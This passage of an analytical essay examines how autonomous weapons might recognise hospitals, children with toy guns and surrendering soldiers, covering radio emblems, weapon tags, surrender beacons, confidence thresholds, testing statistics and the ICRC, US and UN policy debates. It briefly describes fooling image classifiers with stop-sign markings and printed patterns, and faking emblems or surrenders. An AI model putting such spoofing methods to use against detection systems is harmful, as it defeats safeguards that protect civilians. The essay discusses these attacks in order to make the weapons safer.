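Checking in several steps whether a site is protected would address errors like the one in Kunduz, where a gunship crew had a description that happened to fit a hospital. Each step checks the one before, so an enemy who copied a hospital's radar signal and broadcast it from an ammunition store would fail the database check. But more steps also create more points of failure, since the weapon may be unable to reach the database, someone may jam the signal, or walls may block the tag's reply. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a person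 could decide unclear cases, but the weapon would need a radio link.

The tag's reply may also arrive too late. Hinck and colleagues give ranges from a few metres to about 2 km, depending on the type of tag. A missile flying at 250 m/s covers 2 km in eight seconds, but if obstacles cut the range to 100 m, it has only 0.4 seconds to receive the reply and turn away. The radar signal carries much further, so a cautious designer would make the weapon start turning away as soon as it detects that signal and resume the attack only if the later checks failed.

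Because people can't see or photograph electronic emblems, an army might reasonably fear that its enemy would misuse them to protect military targets. A drone might abandon an attack because of a false emblem without its operators ever finding out. Hinck and colleagues therefore want each emblem to carry a digital certificate, like those that browsers use to check websites. They suggest the ICRC as the trusted body that would issue the certificates and could revoke them after misuse. A standard certificate takes up one or two kilobytes, but a simple tag without its own power source holds only about one, so engineers would have to shorten the certificate. Even a valid certificate would prove only that the ICRC had approved the site, and fighters could have moved a mortar there since.

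States could also cheat in the other direction. Hinck and colleagues point out that an army could switch off the feature and blame a software fault.

### Tags on every rifle

Wounded soldiers and people trying to surrender can't carry a radar transmitter, so Hinck and colleagues propose putting a radio tag on every portable weapon instead. An attacking system would read the tags and treat anyone without one as protected.

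| Person | Tag detected | Treated as | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child with a toy gun | no | protected | yes |
| Farmer with a hoe | no | protected | yes |
| Shepherd with a tagged rifle | yes | possible target | no |
| Wounded soldier lying on his rifle | yes | possible target | no |
| Fighter who has removed his tag | no | protected | no |

Tagging weapons is the only design here that completely solves the toy-gun problem, because even a realistic toy has no tag. It works by detecting weapons more reliably, so it is still open to the objection that carrying a weapon doesn't make a person a lawful target. A soldier who drops his rifle and steps back might still be close enough for the tag reader to associate him with it.

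Hinck and colleagues suggest that software could learn to distinguish active soldiers from injured ones by how their tags move. They cite a system that used tags to detect unusual behaviour by elderly people at home. But the software might mistake a waiting sniper for a wounded soldier, because both may move very little.

The rule requires every manufacturer to tag new weapons, and every state and armed group to tag the weapons it already has. But a tag makes its owner easier to find and attack, and removing it would give him the protection of a civilian, so every fighter has a strong reason to remove it. Once many had done so, their enemies would have little reason to keep sparing people without tags.

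Hinck and colleagues propose training software on visible-light and thermal video to recognise wounded, surrendering or unarmed people who are not marked by a radio signal. They would collect footage from the internet, balance day and night scenes, and teach the software to interpret posture. They report no experiments. Labelling the footage would be difficult, because someone would have to decide whether a motionless man in a drone video was wounded, dead or hiding, and only a man who is hiding may be a lawful target.

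### Surrender beacons

Sparrow considers a device that soldiers would switch on to surrender. It would send an agreed signal on an agreed frequency, so the weapon would not have to recognise raised arms. He finds this fairly plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, where the signal would also help human forces recognise a surrender. He finds it harder to imagine every infantryman carrying one, and calls it "wildly implausible" that militias and insurgents could afford them.

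A surrender beacon would replace image recognition only if states agreed that anyone who had not switched one on remained a target, because otherwise the weapon would still have to recognise all the older signals of surrender. Under that agreement, a soldier who had lost his beacon, or whose battery was flat, could not surrender to the machine.

A broken beacon leaves a man who has raised his hands exposed to attack, while a broken rifle tag spares a fighter. The beacon's failure is much worse in humanitarian terms, but armies would probably find it easier to accept, because a lost or broken beacon would not shield their enemies.

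Sparrow leaves open whether the agreement would be acceptable. The rule against ordering that there be no survivors seems to count against a weapon that may attack people who are plainly surrendering. But no policy can guarantee that every surrender succeeds, so a designer who provided for the beacon might have done enough. That defence is convincing only if the soldiers facing the weapon have beacons.

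### False emblems and false surrenders

Combatants have a reason to fake any signal that stops an attack. Galliott and Scholz reply that an enemy who protects himself with a false red cross commits perfidy, and that the attempt could even help the attacker, since planners could compare the symbols they see with the Red Cross's knowledge of its sites and investigate any that don't match. MinAI also responds only to protected objects that the planners did not expect, so planners who already know about a false emblem can take it into account before launch. The weapon also keeps a log for later review.

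These replies work fairly well for buildings, but there is no register of soldiers who are about to surrender, so a weapon has nothing to compare a surrender with. The exception for expected objects also removes the veto when the planners' expectations are wrong. Israeli troops in Shuja'iyya had suspected that written pleas for help were a trap, and a weapon programmed to expect false pleas would have ignored real ones.

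Sparrow also points out that soldiers who fake a surrender may later surrender sincerely. If soldiers raise their hands and then open fire when the weapon turns away, it could plausibly recognise this as perfidy. But if the same soldiers raise their hands again, the weapon would need to determine their intentions with great certainty before attacking. If it sends back no video, the people who could punish the first deception may never learn of it.

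An enemy could also alter an image in ways that people wouldn't notice. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which marks that looked like wear on a stop sign made a neural network classify it as a 45 mph speed sign every time. Another team pointed out that the original researchers had cropped the images to the sign by hand, and found that a system that located the sign itself before classifying it was right every time. Galliott and Scholz found this reassuring but called for more research. Researchers have since used printed patterns to fool detectors too, so that reassurance is out of date.

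It would be safer for an autonomous weapon to stop its attack when it loses its sensor. A soldier might blind the camera with a laser and then surrender, or blind it while a wounded man lies beside him. These cases are dismissed too quickly in the argument that a weapon doesn't need a veto on attacking protected people and places once a target has damaged it, because a hospital or a surrendering soldier wouldn't damage a weapon in self-defence.

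### Attacking the rifle instead of the soldier

Other designs limit what the weapon attacks, so that a mistake does less harm. Sparrow discusses proposals by John Canning, an early participant in American policy debates, for autonomous weapons that would attack only unmanned machines, only people who are firing, or only the enemy's weapons. Canning imagined machines that would destroy rifles with diamond-tipped saws.

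A weapon that attacked only people who were firing would spare children with toy guns and soldiers with their hands up, provided it could detect a real shot and tell who had fired it. Sparrow objects on military grounds that enemy troops would quickly learn to stop shooting when the machine came near, which is lawful, and that it could not attack them while they moved or waited in ambush. He concedes that the weapon would still be useful if enemy troops stopped firing whenever it flew overhead.

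Attacking equipment or using "non-lethal" weapons reduces the harm, but a shot that disables a tank's gun can still kill the crew, and a rubber bullet can kill a person it hits in the temple. Sparrow concludes that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked even with these weapons, so the machine would still need to recognise them.

### How sure is sure enough

All the software described so far has to deal with uncertain evidence. Abstention means that a weapon refuses to classify or attack when its evidence is too weak. One way to set the limit is to compare the harm of a wrongful attack, *C*, with the benefit of a rightful one, *B*. If the probability that the target is lawful is *p*, and holding fire counts as zero, the expected value of attacking is

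*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive only when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a rightful one is good, the weapon should attack only when the probability that the attack is rightful is above 0.99.

| Harm of a wrongful attack, as a multiple of the benefit of a rightful one | Attack only if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.99 |
| 999 | 0.999 |

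The drone that mistook a hoe for a rifle had a threshold of 0.80. By this reasoning, its designers implicitly treated killing a farmer as only four times as bad as letting a fighter go.

The threshold works only if the scores are accurate. Out of 100 detections with a well-calibrated score of 0.99, one is wrong. With *C* at 99 and *B* at 1, the benefit of 99 rightful attacks equals the harm of one wrongful attack. If ten of the 100 detections are wrong instead, the benefit falls to 90 and the harm rises to 990, although the scores are the same.

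Engineers can correct such scores by running the detector on labelled images it was not trained on and adjusting the scores to match how often it was right. Here they would lower 0.99 to 0.90, and the weapon would hold fire in all 100 cases. But the correction may fail in a different place. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* points out that equipment with a poor average record can be more reliable than its rivals in a particular environment. Likewise, a detector adjusted for one valley may be the best choice there but a bad one across the border.

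The probability must also be that the person is a lawful target, which no adjustment to a score for "rifle" can supply.

Abstention can't catch errors that the software makes with confidence, as it did in the US Air Force's missile test. Sparrow makes a similar point about weapons that consult a person only in some cases. If the system fails to detect a surrender, that surrender won't trigger a consultation.

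The law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. Unlike this calculation, that presumption sets no rate for trading civilian deaths against missed fighters. The calculation also lets the attacker choose the values. An army that valued each rightful attack at 25 instead of 1, perhaps because the fighters were about to kill its own troops, would lower the threshold from 0.99 to about 0.80 without learning anything more about the person in view. The calculation helps show what a threshold implies, but using a weapon that satisfies it may still be unlawful.

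### Looking again from another side

A weapon can take more images when its confidence in a classification is too low. Suppose a detector wrongly labels 10% of farmers as armed in any one image. If its errors were independent, it would mislabel the same farmer in all of three images only 0.1% of the time. But if 8% of the farmers were carrying something that always looks like a rifle from the side being viewed, and chance caused the rest of the errors, three images would remove nearly all the chance errors and the detector would still mislabel about 8% of the farmers.

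Removing the other errors requires moving the camera, as the American helicopter crew did before they recognised the children digging in a road. Under Arkin's governor, a robot whose certainty is below the threshold could manoeuvre to raise it. Moving would also help when a person's legs are hidden, which made people much harder to detect in the 2025 pedestrian tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues. A drone that climbed might see over a wall hiding the legs.

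A drone circling at 20 m/s with a radius of 50 m takes about eight seconds to reach the opposite side of the circle. Circling gives a soldier more time to surrender but also to shoot the drone down, and a missile in its final dive can't do it.

Designers must also decide how to combine several looks at the same person. It is safer to require every look to agree before an attack, and to stop if any look shows a surrender. If each look recognises a surrender 60% of the time and the errors are independent, at least one of three looks will recognise it 94% of the time. Stopping after any one look also causes more false alarms. If each look has a 5% chance of wrongly registering a surrender, three looks raise the chance to 14%.

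### Several sensors

Sensor fusion combines readings from different kinds of sensor. The software can merge the readings before classifying them, or classify each sensor's data separately and then combine the scores. For example, a thermal camera could find a person, radar could check for the echo of a gun, and a microphone could pick up a call for help.

In the village of 1,000 people with 20 fighters, one detector flagged 95% of the fighters and 5% of everyone else. The table shows the results if the weapon required two or three sensors to agree, assuming each sensor had the same error rates and their errors were independent.

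| Sensors that must agree | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 2 | 18 | about 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 17 | about 0.1 | 99% |

Three independent sensors would narrowly pass the 0.99 threshold and miss only two more fighters than one sensor would. This large gain depends almost entirely on the sensors making errors independently. Thick smoke can degrade both visible and infrared images. A steel hoe could fool a camera with its shape and a radar with its echo. If all three sensors made the same mistakes, the share of correct flags would stay at 28%.

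Fusion can also attach one sensor's reading to the wrong person. If a radar and a camera are misaligned by one degree, their readings are nearly 90 cm apart at 50 m and almost 9 m apart at 500 m. A rule that matches a gun's echo to a warm body within half a metre could then assign a soldier's rifle to the child next to him.

*Compliance by Design I*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, describes Lattice, software that proposes actions for unmanned vehicles but does not authorise lethal force. Lattice combines sensor data on one screen so that operators can check a target before they approve an attack. The article argues that this clarity helps commanders take the precautions the law requires. The screen could make those precautions harder to take if it replaced conflicting readings with a single label. If the software labels an object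 "rifle" when the camera detected one and the radar did not, the operator needs to know that the sensors disagreed.

### Scenes the software has not learned

Engineers can add a check for unfamiliar scenes so that a detector does not force everything into the labels it was trained on. One method compares the network's internal description of a new image, a long list of numbers, with those of the training images, and withholds a label if the new one is too far from all of them. Another runs several separately trained networks and withholds a label if their predictions conflict.

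Software can check whether a scene is unlike its training images and, if so, withhold its labels. This check is meant for cases like Maven's move from Afghanistan to the Philippines, where its success rate fell sharply. In the green jungle, a perfect check would have withheld nearly all the labels, and users would have been tempted to relax the limit on how unfamiliar a scene could be. If the check caught only 80% of unfamiliar scenes, the software would label 200 out of 1,000 jungle scenes without any warning.

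The check also measures whether an image looks unusual, so it can miss a wrong label on an ordinary-looking image, such as one of a man holding a hoe in a familiar field. Several networks trained on the same pictures may all misclassify his hoe as a rifle, and their agreement would make the wrong label look more certain.

### A pause before attacking someone who may be surrendering

*Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026) applies abstention to surrender. It argues that military software should be able to flag a possible surrender, hold fire while the doubt remains and pass the case to a person if there is time. Nardacci thinks an army should have to justify leaving this feature out if it was feasible, but he doesn't claim that the law already requires it or that the technical problem is solved. The working paper is advocacy and reports no test results. Nardacci founded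 the Human Flag Association, which campaigns for such safeguards.

In one of his hypothetical cases, a surveillance drone labels a man "still present in threat zone" after he has raised his hands. The label is true, but the software has no category for surrender, so the operator gets no hint that the man may now be protected from attack. A flag reading "possible surrender" could prompt the operator to look more closely, even if the software was often wrong.

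Nardacci accepts that enemies will fake surrenders, but argues that the law's protections still apply even though some signals are false. He recognises that software tuned to reject fakes will miss more real surrenders, and wants designers to document the balance they choose. He would call the feature feasible only if, among other conditions, a prototype works in a relevant environment, there are enough labelled examples of surrender, and the response is fast enough for the weapon. The gesture collections in the laboratory tests contain no surrenders, so they would not meet the requirement for labelled examples.

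Short engagement times also limit the pause. Nardacci notes that people take roughly 0.15 to 0.3 seconds to react to a simple signal they are expecting, and that a decision about lethal force can take seconds. The small drone approaching the trench left only about two and a half seconds for the operator to react and decide, and the software would use part of that time before alerting him. A drone that can hover could wait for an answer, but one that can't would have to turn away before requesting a decision, because otherwise it could reach the man before the operator answered.

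## Rules, testing and human control

An army that doubts whether its software would detect a surrender in time can also restrict what the weapon may attack, where and for how long it operates, and who must approve each attack. Each limit deals with a different error without improving the sensor.

| Limit | Error it makes less likely | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons aimed at people | Software takes a child, a farmer or a surrendering soldier for a target | People near or inside a targeted vehicle die |
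| Only objects that are military by nature | The weapon hits a bus or lorry that has gone back to civilian use | A civilian vehicle resembles a military one |
| No populated areas | The weapon attacks civilians or overlooks them | Soldiers surrender there, or a civilian has stayed behind |
| Short time between activation and attack | The scene changes after someone has checked it | The first check was wrong, or nobody made one |
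| Human approval | The software makes a mistake that a person can see | The person makes the same mistake |
| Testing and legal review | An army fields a weapon that often fails in known conditions | The weapon meets conditions that nobody tested |

### A ban on targeting people

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons designed or used "to be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The proposal also covers any target profile that represents a person. The ban would prevent the toy-gun and surrender errors even if recognition did not improve, because weapons could not attack based on how they classified a person, correctly or not.

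The ICRC points out that people's legal status can change, and that a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands could produce much the same sensor readings as one lifting his rifle to shoot. In its position paper, it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It is especially worried about swarms. One drone that can't recognise surrender may kill one man who has given up, but hundreds of them could leave no survivors, and it is illegal to fight on the basis that there will be none. Police forces and armed groups might also acquire or modify the weapons.

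Landmines are the ICRC's main precedent. In 1996 states agreed on fencing, monitoring and time limits for mines. A year later, most of them decided that this was not enough for mines that a person sets off and banned those, while anti-vehicle mines stayed legal. The ICRC thinks bans work best before armies field a weapon, as with blinding lasers. If the reports of Russia's V2U and the Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut are accurate, it may be too late to ban autonomous weapons that early.

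At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new preventive restrictions on autonomous weapons, which it argued could significantly reduce harm, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of human control.

Russia offered no evidence for the reduction in harm, but Wood's comparison of a drone with a bomb suggests a better argument for regulated use. If civilians have fled a stretch of the front and the alternative is shelling a trench, a drone that attacked only men holding rifles might spare a medic whom a shell would have killed. A ban on the drone would still allow the shelling. The comparison with mines is also imperfect, because a mine can lie in the ground for decades, while a small drone's battery lasts well under a day.

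The ICRC's concern about farmers and children applies much less in that trench, but its concern about surrender still applies. Regulation would have to require the drone to recognise surrendering soldiers, and nobody has published a test showing that a drone can do this. Regulation would also have to keep the drone out of the next village, where the same software would still run.

A ban would also be difficult to police. A drone that targets vehicles already has a camera and a computer, so its owner might turn it into a prohibited weapon by loading a different detector. Inspectors would need to read its software, which an army can encrypt.

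### People inside and beside the target

The ICRC would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. This would have ruled out the attack in Zaporizhzhia, where the drones were apparently looking for propane tanks. Such targets are also easier for software to tell apart from civilian objects. The ICRC says a merchant ship is unlikely to match the sound and shape of an enemy submarine, whereas utility trucks taken over by soldiers look like the trucks in which civilians are fleeing.

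Neither limit protects a child standing beside a tank or a surrendering tank crew. Even after the crew have signalled their surrender and climbed down, the tank still matches the profile "tank", and the blast will kill them although the weapon targeted only the tank.

To prevent this, the weapon would still need to detect people so that it could hold fire. A treaty that bans person detectors outright would therefore remove a useful safeguard. The ICRC's wording seems to avoid this problem, because it prohibits weapons that are triggered by a person's presence but not software that holds fire when it detects someone. But a detector that misses children more often than adults, as those in the pedestrian tests did, would still give children less protection.

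### Where and for how long

The ICRC also wants autonomous weapons used only where there are no civilians. In the village of 1,000 people, this would remove all 49 false positives if everyone except the fighters had left. But in any cleared zone, wounded or surrendering fighters and anyone who had hidden instead of leaving would be in as much danger as before.

An empty area may not stay empty. Suppose an operator checks that a field has no civilians in it and then activates a weapon there. If people cross the field at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is

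1 − *e*^(−*t*/2)

| Time the weapon is active | Chance that a civilian enters |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.1% |
| 10 minutes | 8% |
| 1 hour | 39% |
| 6 hours | 95% |

In this example, cutting the time from an hour to ten minutes removes about four-fifths of the risk. A smaller area also lowers the risk, since fewer people will cross it. But real movement isn't random. A school day ends, or shelling starts in the next village and forty people arrive together, so a commander would need to know both the place and the average.

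A short interval only preserves whatever the operator knew at the start, so it doesn't help if nobody has looked into the trench.

A cap on the number of strikes limits how often a weapon can repeat an error. If the software mistakes a certain kind of crutch for a rifle, a drone limited to three strikes can attack because of that mistake at most three times. But fifty such drones could do so 150 times, so the cap would have to apply to the whole operation.

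Limits on where a weapon may attack also depend on navigation. A drone that has lost its position can't determine whether it has left the permitted zone, and jamming of satellite signals is routine in Ukraine. A cautious design would stop the drone from attacking once its position became too uncertain.

### What the operator must see

Human approval can mean that the weapon waits until a person says yes, or that it attacks unless a person says no. Under the second arrangement, someone who is distracted for ten seconds lets the attack go ahead.

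In either case the operator needs a current picture of the person, sharp enough to show the person's hands and wide enough to show what is happening nearby. In the toy-gun scenario, a close-up of either child might leave out the mother running after them. If the screen shows only "armed person, 0.83", without the basis for the label or any disagreement between sensors, the operator cannot check whether the label is right.

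Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that if operators of decision-support systems can't tell that the software's inference is unreliable, they are applying the law to a version of events they can't test. The briefing explicitly excludes autonomous weapons, but an operator who must approve a weapon's attacks is in much the same position.

The small drone in the trench example flies at 20 m/s. Suppose its video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, he takes five seconds to look and decide, his command takes 0.1 seconds to return, and the drone needs one second to turn away. That totals 6.4 seconds, so the drone must request the operator's decision when it is at least 128 m from the target. At that distance, each pixel of its camera covers 12.8 cm, so a standing adult is 14 pixels tall and a raised arm is less than one pixel thick.

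The operator would therefore have to decide before he could see whether the man's hands were up, because they would become visible only at about 50 m, when it would be too late to ask for a decision. A lens with four times the magnification would make the arm about three pixels thick at 128 m, and a drone that could hover would remove the deadline. The five seconds are an assumption, and an operator who also had to consider bystanders would probably need longer.

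The quality of human review also depends on how many drones each operator supervises. If each drone proposes a target every two minutes and a proper check takes 15 seconds, one operator working without a break can handle eight drones. With twenty drones, the operator has only six seconds for each proposal, which makes the quick acceptance that one Maven user described more likely.

Human Rights Watch argues that a party can't excuse limited checking by saying that war allows no more time if it chose a method that shortened the time. The ICRC similarly concludes that the rules on precautions may require a commander to choose a weapon that lets a person step in and reduce civilian harm over an autonomous one, if using it is feasible.

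### When the link is jammed

When jamming cuts the operator off from a drone, the drone can't attack if it needs the operator's approval, but it will go ahead unsupervised if it needs a veto to stop it. A requirement for "human control" that allows either arrangement leaves open whether a drone will attack after losing contact with its operator.

Jamming is also one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. If every drone had to abort its attack when its link failed, an enemy could protect a trench from drones with a radio jammer. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, but the cable limits their range and can snag or break.

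As a compromise, a person could choose the target while the communications link works, and the software could follow that target if the link is lost. The first version of the American directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, took this approach for unmanned systems whose operators select the targets. If such a system lost its link, it was not to pick new targets by itself. This prevents the software from choosing a wrong target, but it could still kill the person the operator chose after he has raised his hands to surrender.

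Where supervision isn't feasible, the ICRC wants weapons to destroy or disable themselves, with a backup that switches them off. A 1907 treaty already required certain naval mines to become harmless once their user lost control of them. The ICRC adds that such a device doesn't by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. It would also do little to protect someone who surrenders ten seconds before it acts.

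### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether using it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The state carries out the review itself and need not publish the result.

According to the ICRC, reviewers must be satisfied that the weapon can be used lawfully in its normal or expected circumstances. They must be able to predict what it will do, and must review it again if a change affects how it selects or attacks targets. A reviewer might accept an anti-tank drone for open desert but reject it for a town, or reject any version that attacks people. A particular attack with an approved weapon can still be illegal, because the review covers only the expected conditions.

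The ICRC thinks rigorous reviews should already produce many of the limits it wants, but doesn't think they can replace a treaty. States disagree about what the law requires, so two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

Reviewers also depend on the tests. Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and that it is now being tested in combat. Engineers can prove mathematically that some simple programs behave correctly, but this is hard to do for a system that works with probabilities, so they rely on simulations and trials. Human Rights Watch says withdrawing a system after it fails isn't enough, because the failure has already affected people.

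### Three thousand trials without a mistake

How many trials would a reviewer need? If a weapon has a probability *p* of making an error in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the error rate above which a weapon would have had less than one chance in twenty of such a clean result. For small *p* the expression is close to *e*^(−*np*), and *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, so

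upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

To claim an error rate below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. If errors occur, they need more trials.

| Errors observed | Trials needed to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

A test with no errors doesn't show that the true error rate is one in 1,000, since the rate might be far lower. But a small test rules out only very high error rates. In the Ukrainian guidance trials, each company needed two hits. If a drone hit on both of its first two attempts, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78% for its miss rate, because a drone that misses 78% of the time still has about a 5% chance of hitting twice in a row (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Two hits therefore can't establish reliability, though the organisers no doubt had other reasons to recommend the drone.

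Even one in 1,000 may be too high for a fleet of drones that examines tens of thousands of civilians over a campaign.

The trials must also be independent, and this is where many impressive totals would shrink. Three thousand video frames of one man with a hoe amount to little more than one trial. Suppose testers use 30 actors and film each of them 100 times. If *m* is the number of trials per actor and *ρ* is the correlation between trials with the same actor, the effective number of trials is roughly

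*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 275 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

### Children and surrender in the test

The bound applies only to the kinds of people and scenes in the trials. In the street images that Li and colleagues labelled, about 3% of pedestrians were children. If 3% of 3,000 faultless trials involved children, the upper bound for children would be based on only 90 trials and would be 3.3%. A buyer who saw only the overall bound of 0.1% could assume that it applied to children too.

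Testers who want the same assurance for children need 3,000 trials with children. Most should show difficult cases, such as children with toy guns, sticks or crutches, because testers would learn little from 3,000 pictures of children walking to school about how the weapon classifies a child who points a plastic rifle at a soldier. Testers could use an unarmed drone to film children at play if their parents consent, so the trials are feasible, though slow and expensive.

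Testing whether a system recognizes surrender takes more trials because people surrender in different ways and conditions. Four signals (raised hands, a white cloth, lying down beside a dropped rifle, and a written message), each tested at three distances by day and by night, make 24 combinations. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 for every combination would take 72,000 trials without an error. If testers spread 3,000 trials evenly, each combination would get 125, and even with no errors the upper bound on its error rate would be 2.4%. For comparison, the collection of aircraft signals described earlier has 119 clips in total.

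Testing 24 combinations would not be enough either, because they leave out smoke, snow, wounds, and a man who can raise only one arm. A test designer might also not have thought of the piece of cardboard that the two soldiers in Kharkiv held up. Pooling the results is reasonable if the software handles similar conditions in a similar way, but the test has to check whether it does.

A compulsory test of whether weapons recognise the red cross and similar emblems would be much easier to design, because engineers would mainly have to vary the size, angle and lighting of a known shape and the amount of mud on it. Such a test seems a sensible minimum for a weapon with a camera, though it would not protect a child who has no emblem.

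Every software update also weakens the result, since the 3,000 trials tested the old version. Engineers can run the new version on stored images fairly cheaply, but those images can't show how a drone flies, loses camera focus or turns away. They also won't match conditions in a new war zone, and Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

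### American policy

The US Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose second version appeared in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 the US government ordered an update to the directive, which could change any of the requirements described here.

The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they don't necessarily have to approve each strike. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. It must also be tested realistically against an enemy who adapts, and tested again after significant changes.

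Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles are exempt only if they attack equipment, so a weapon that selects people as targets needs this approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approval requirement in urgent cases, but not the legal review.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. "Realistic" testing could mean 30 trials or 30,000, and the officials who approve the weapon decide how many are enough.

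### The text agreed in Geneva

The elements that the UN expert group adopted in September are not binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told the UN meeting that they include a description of autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on accountability. The measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

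The omissions from the draft circulated in July matter more for these errors. The ICRC noted that the draft had no ban on targeting people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. It did call for tests in realistic and variable environments. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France listed the technical features of tests and the legal review of modified weapons among the missing elements. Panama said the draft lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement.

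The UN transcript records Turkey's reading of the text just before the adoption. Turkey understood the references to control as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct human control in every phase. If other states read the text the same way, it doesn't settle whether a drone may continue once its link is jammed.

The states also disagreed about the next step, as their statements in September show.

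| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiate a protocol now, using the agreed elements |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments |
| France | Prepared to negotiate, or to accept another mandate that wins consensus |
| United States | More expert work on how existing law applies and when to review modified weapons |
| India | Continue deliberating, and avoid stigmatising the technology |
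| Turkey | The work should not become the basis of a binding instrument |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should decide how to exercise control |

The review conference opened on 16 November and ran past its last day into the early hours of the 21st. It agreed a two-year mandate that also lets the experts recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The ICRC called this a missed opportunity and repeated its demand for a ban on weapons that target people.

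About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to open formal negotiations failed. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian, says diplomats told the newspaper that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for a compromise.

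The positions of some other states are less clear. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany among those that opposed a new binding law, but also says that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were open to one. France's statement in September fits the second description better. According to Antena 3, China and Iran were also open to a protocol.

In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a text that all the others accept. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa warned in September against moving the talks, because separate forums could deepen divisions. A treaty agreed elsewhere could contain the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, but it would bind only the states that joined, and those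 most likely to build such weapons could stay out.
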